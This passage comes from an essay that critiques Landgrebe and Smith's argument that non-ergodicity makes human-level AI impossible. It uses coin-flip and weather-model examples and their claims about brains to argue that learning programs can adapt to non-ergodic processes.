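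The third step is the weak point of their argument, because a non-ergodic process can still have a future like its past. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet one sentence describes it completely, and a program could learn both multipliers from a few rounds. Landgrebe and Smith accept that people can model this gamble, but say that real complex systems lack its recurring patterns. Their argument then depends on how few patterns real life has, which non-ergodicity alone doesn't settle. Grammar, arithmetic and the behaviour of falling objects are much the same from one year to the next.

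A program can also learn to adapt. For example, suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half only 10%. Someone draws one coin and keeps flipping it. This process is non-ergodic because the coin's long-run average will be either 90% or 10% heads, not the bag's average of 50%. But a program that has learned from many such coins can quickly tell which kind a new coin is. After five heads in a row, the odds are 59,049 to 1 that the coin favours heads.

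Life also produces situations unlike any past case. The second step matters there because no theorem guarantees that a trained model will work in them. The weather model trained without examples of the strongest cyclones failed to forecast them. But a model can still work without a guarantee, just as most bridges stand even though no theorem guarantees that a new design will survive every future storm.

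Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even an exact simulation of a brain would not help, because it would reproduce only one possible course of events and would be no better at forecasting an open-ended world. But a program can match human performance without forecasting the world better than humans do, and without predicting what a particular brain will do.

The largest difficulty for Landgrebe and Smith comes from their own account of the brain. They are materialists, and they write that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. But brains also have only their own and their ancestors' past to learn from, so limited past experience can produce a physical system that copes with new situations. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that the brain does this without a mathematical model, and that nobody can turn what it does into one. That may be true, but it doesn't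 follow from non-ergodicity, which affects both brains and programs.

They make the testable prediction that machines will fail on unseen sequences of tokens if developers keep test material out of training and constantly renew it. Taken literally, this is already false, since language models routinely answer questions phrased in sentences that nobody has written before. A fairer test would use unfamiliar kinds of problem and compare the program with people who are equally new to them.
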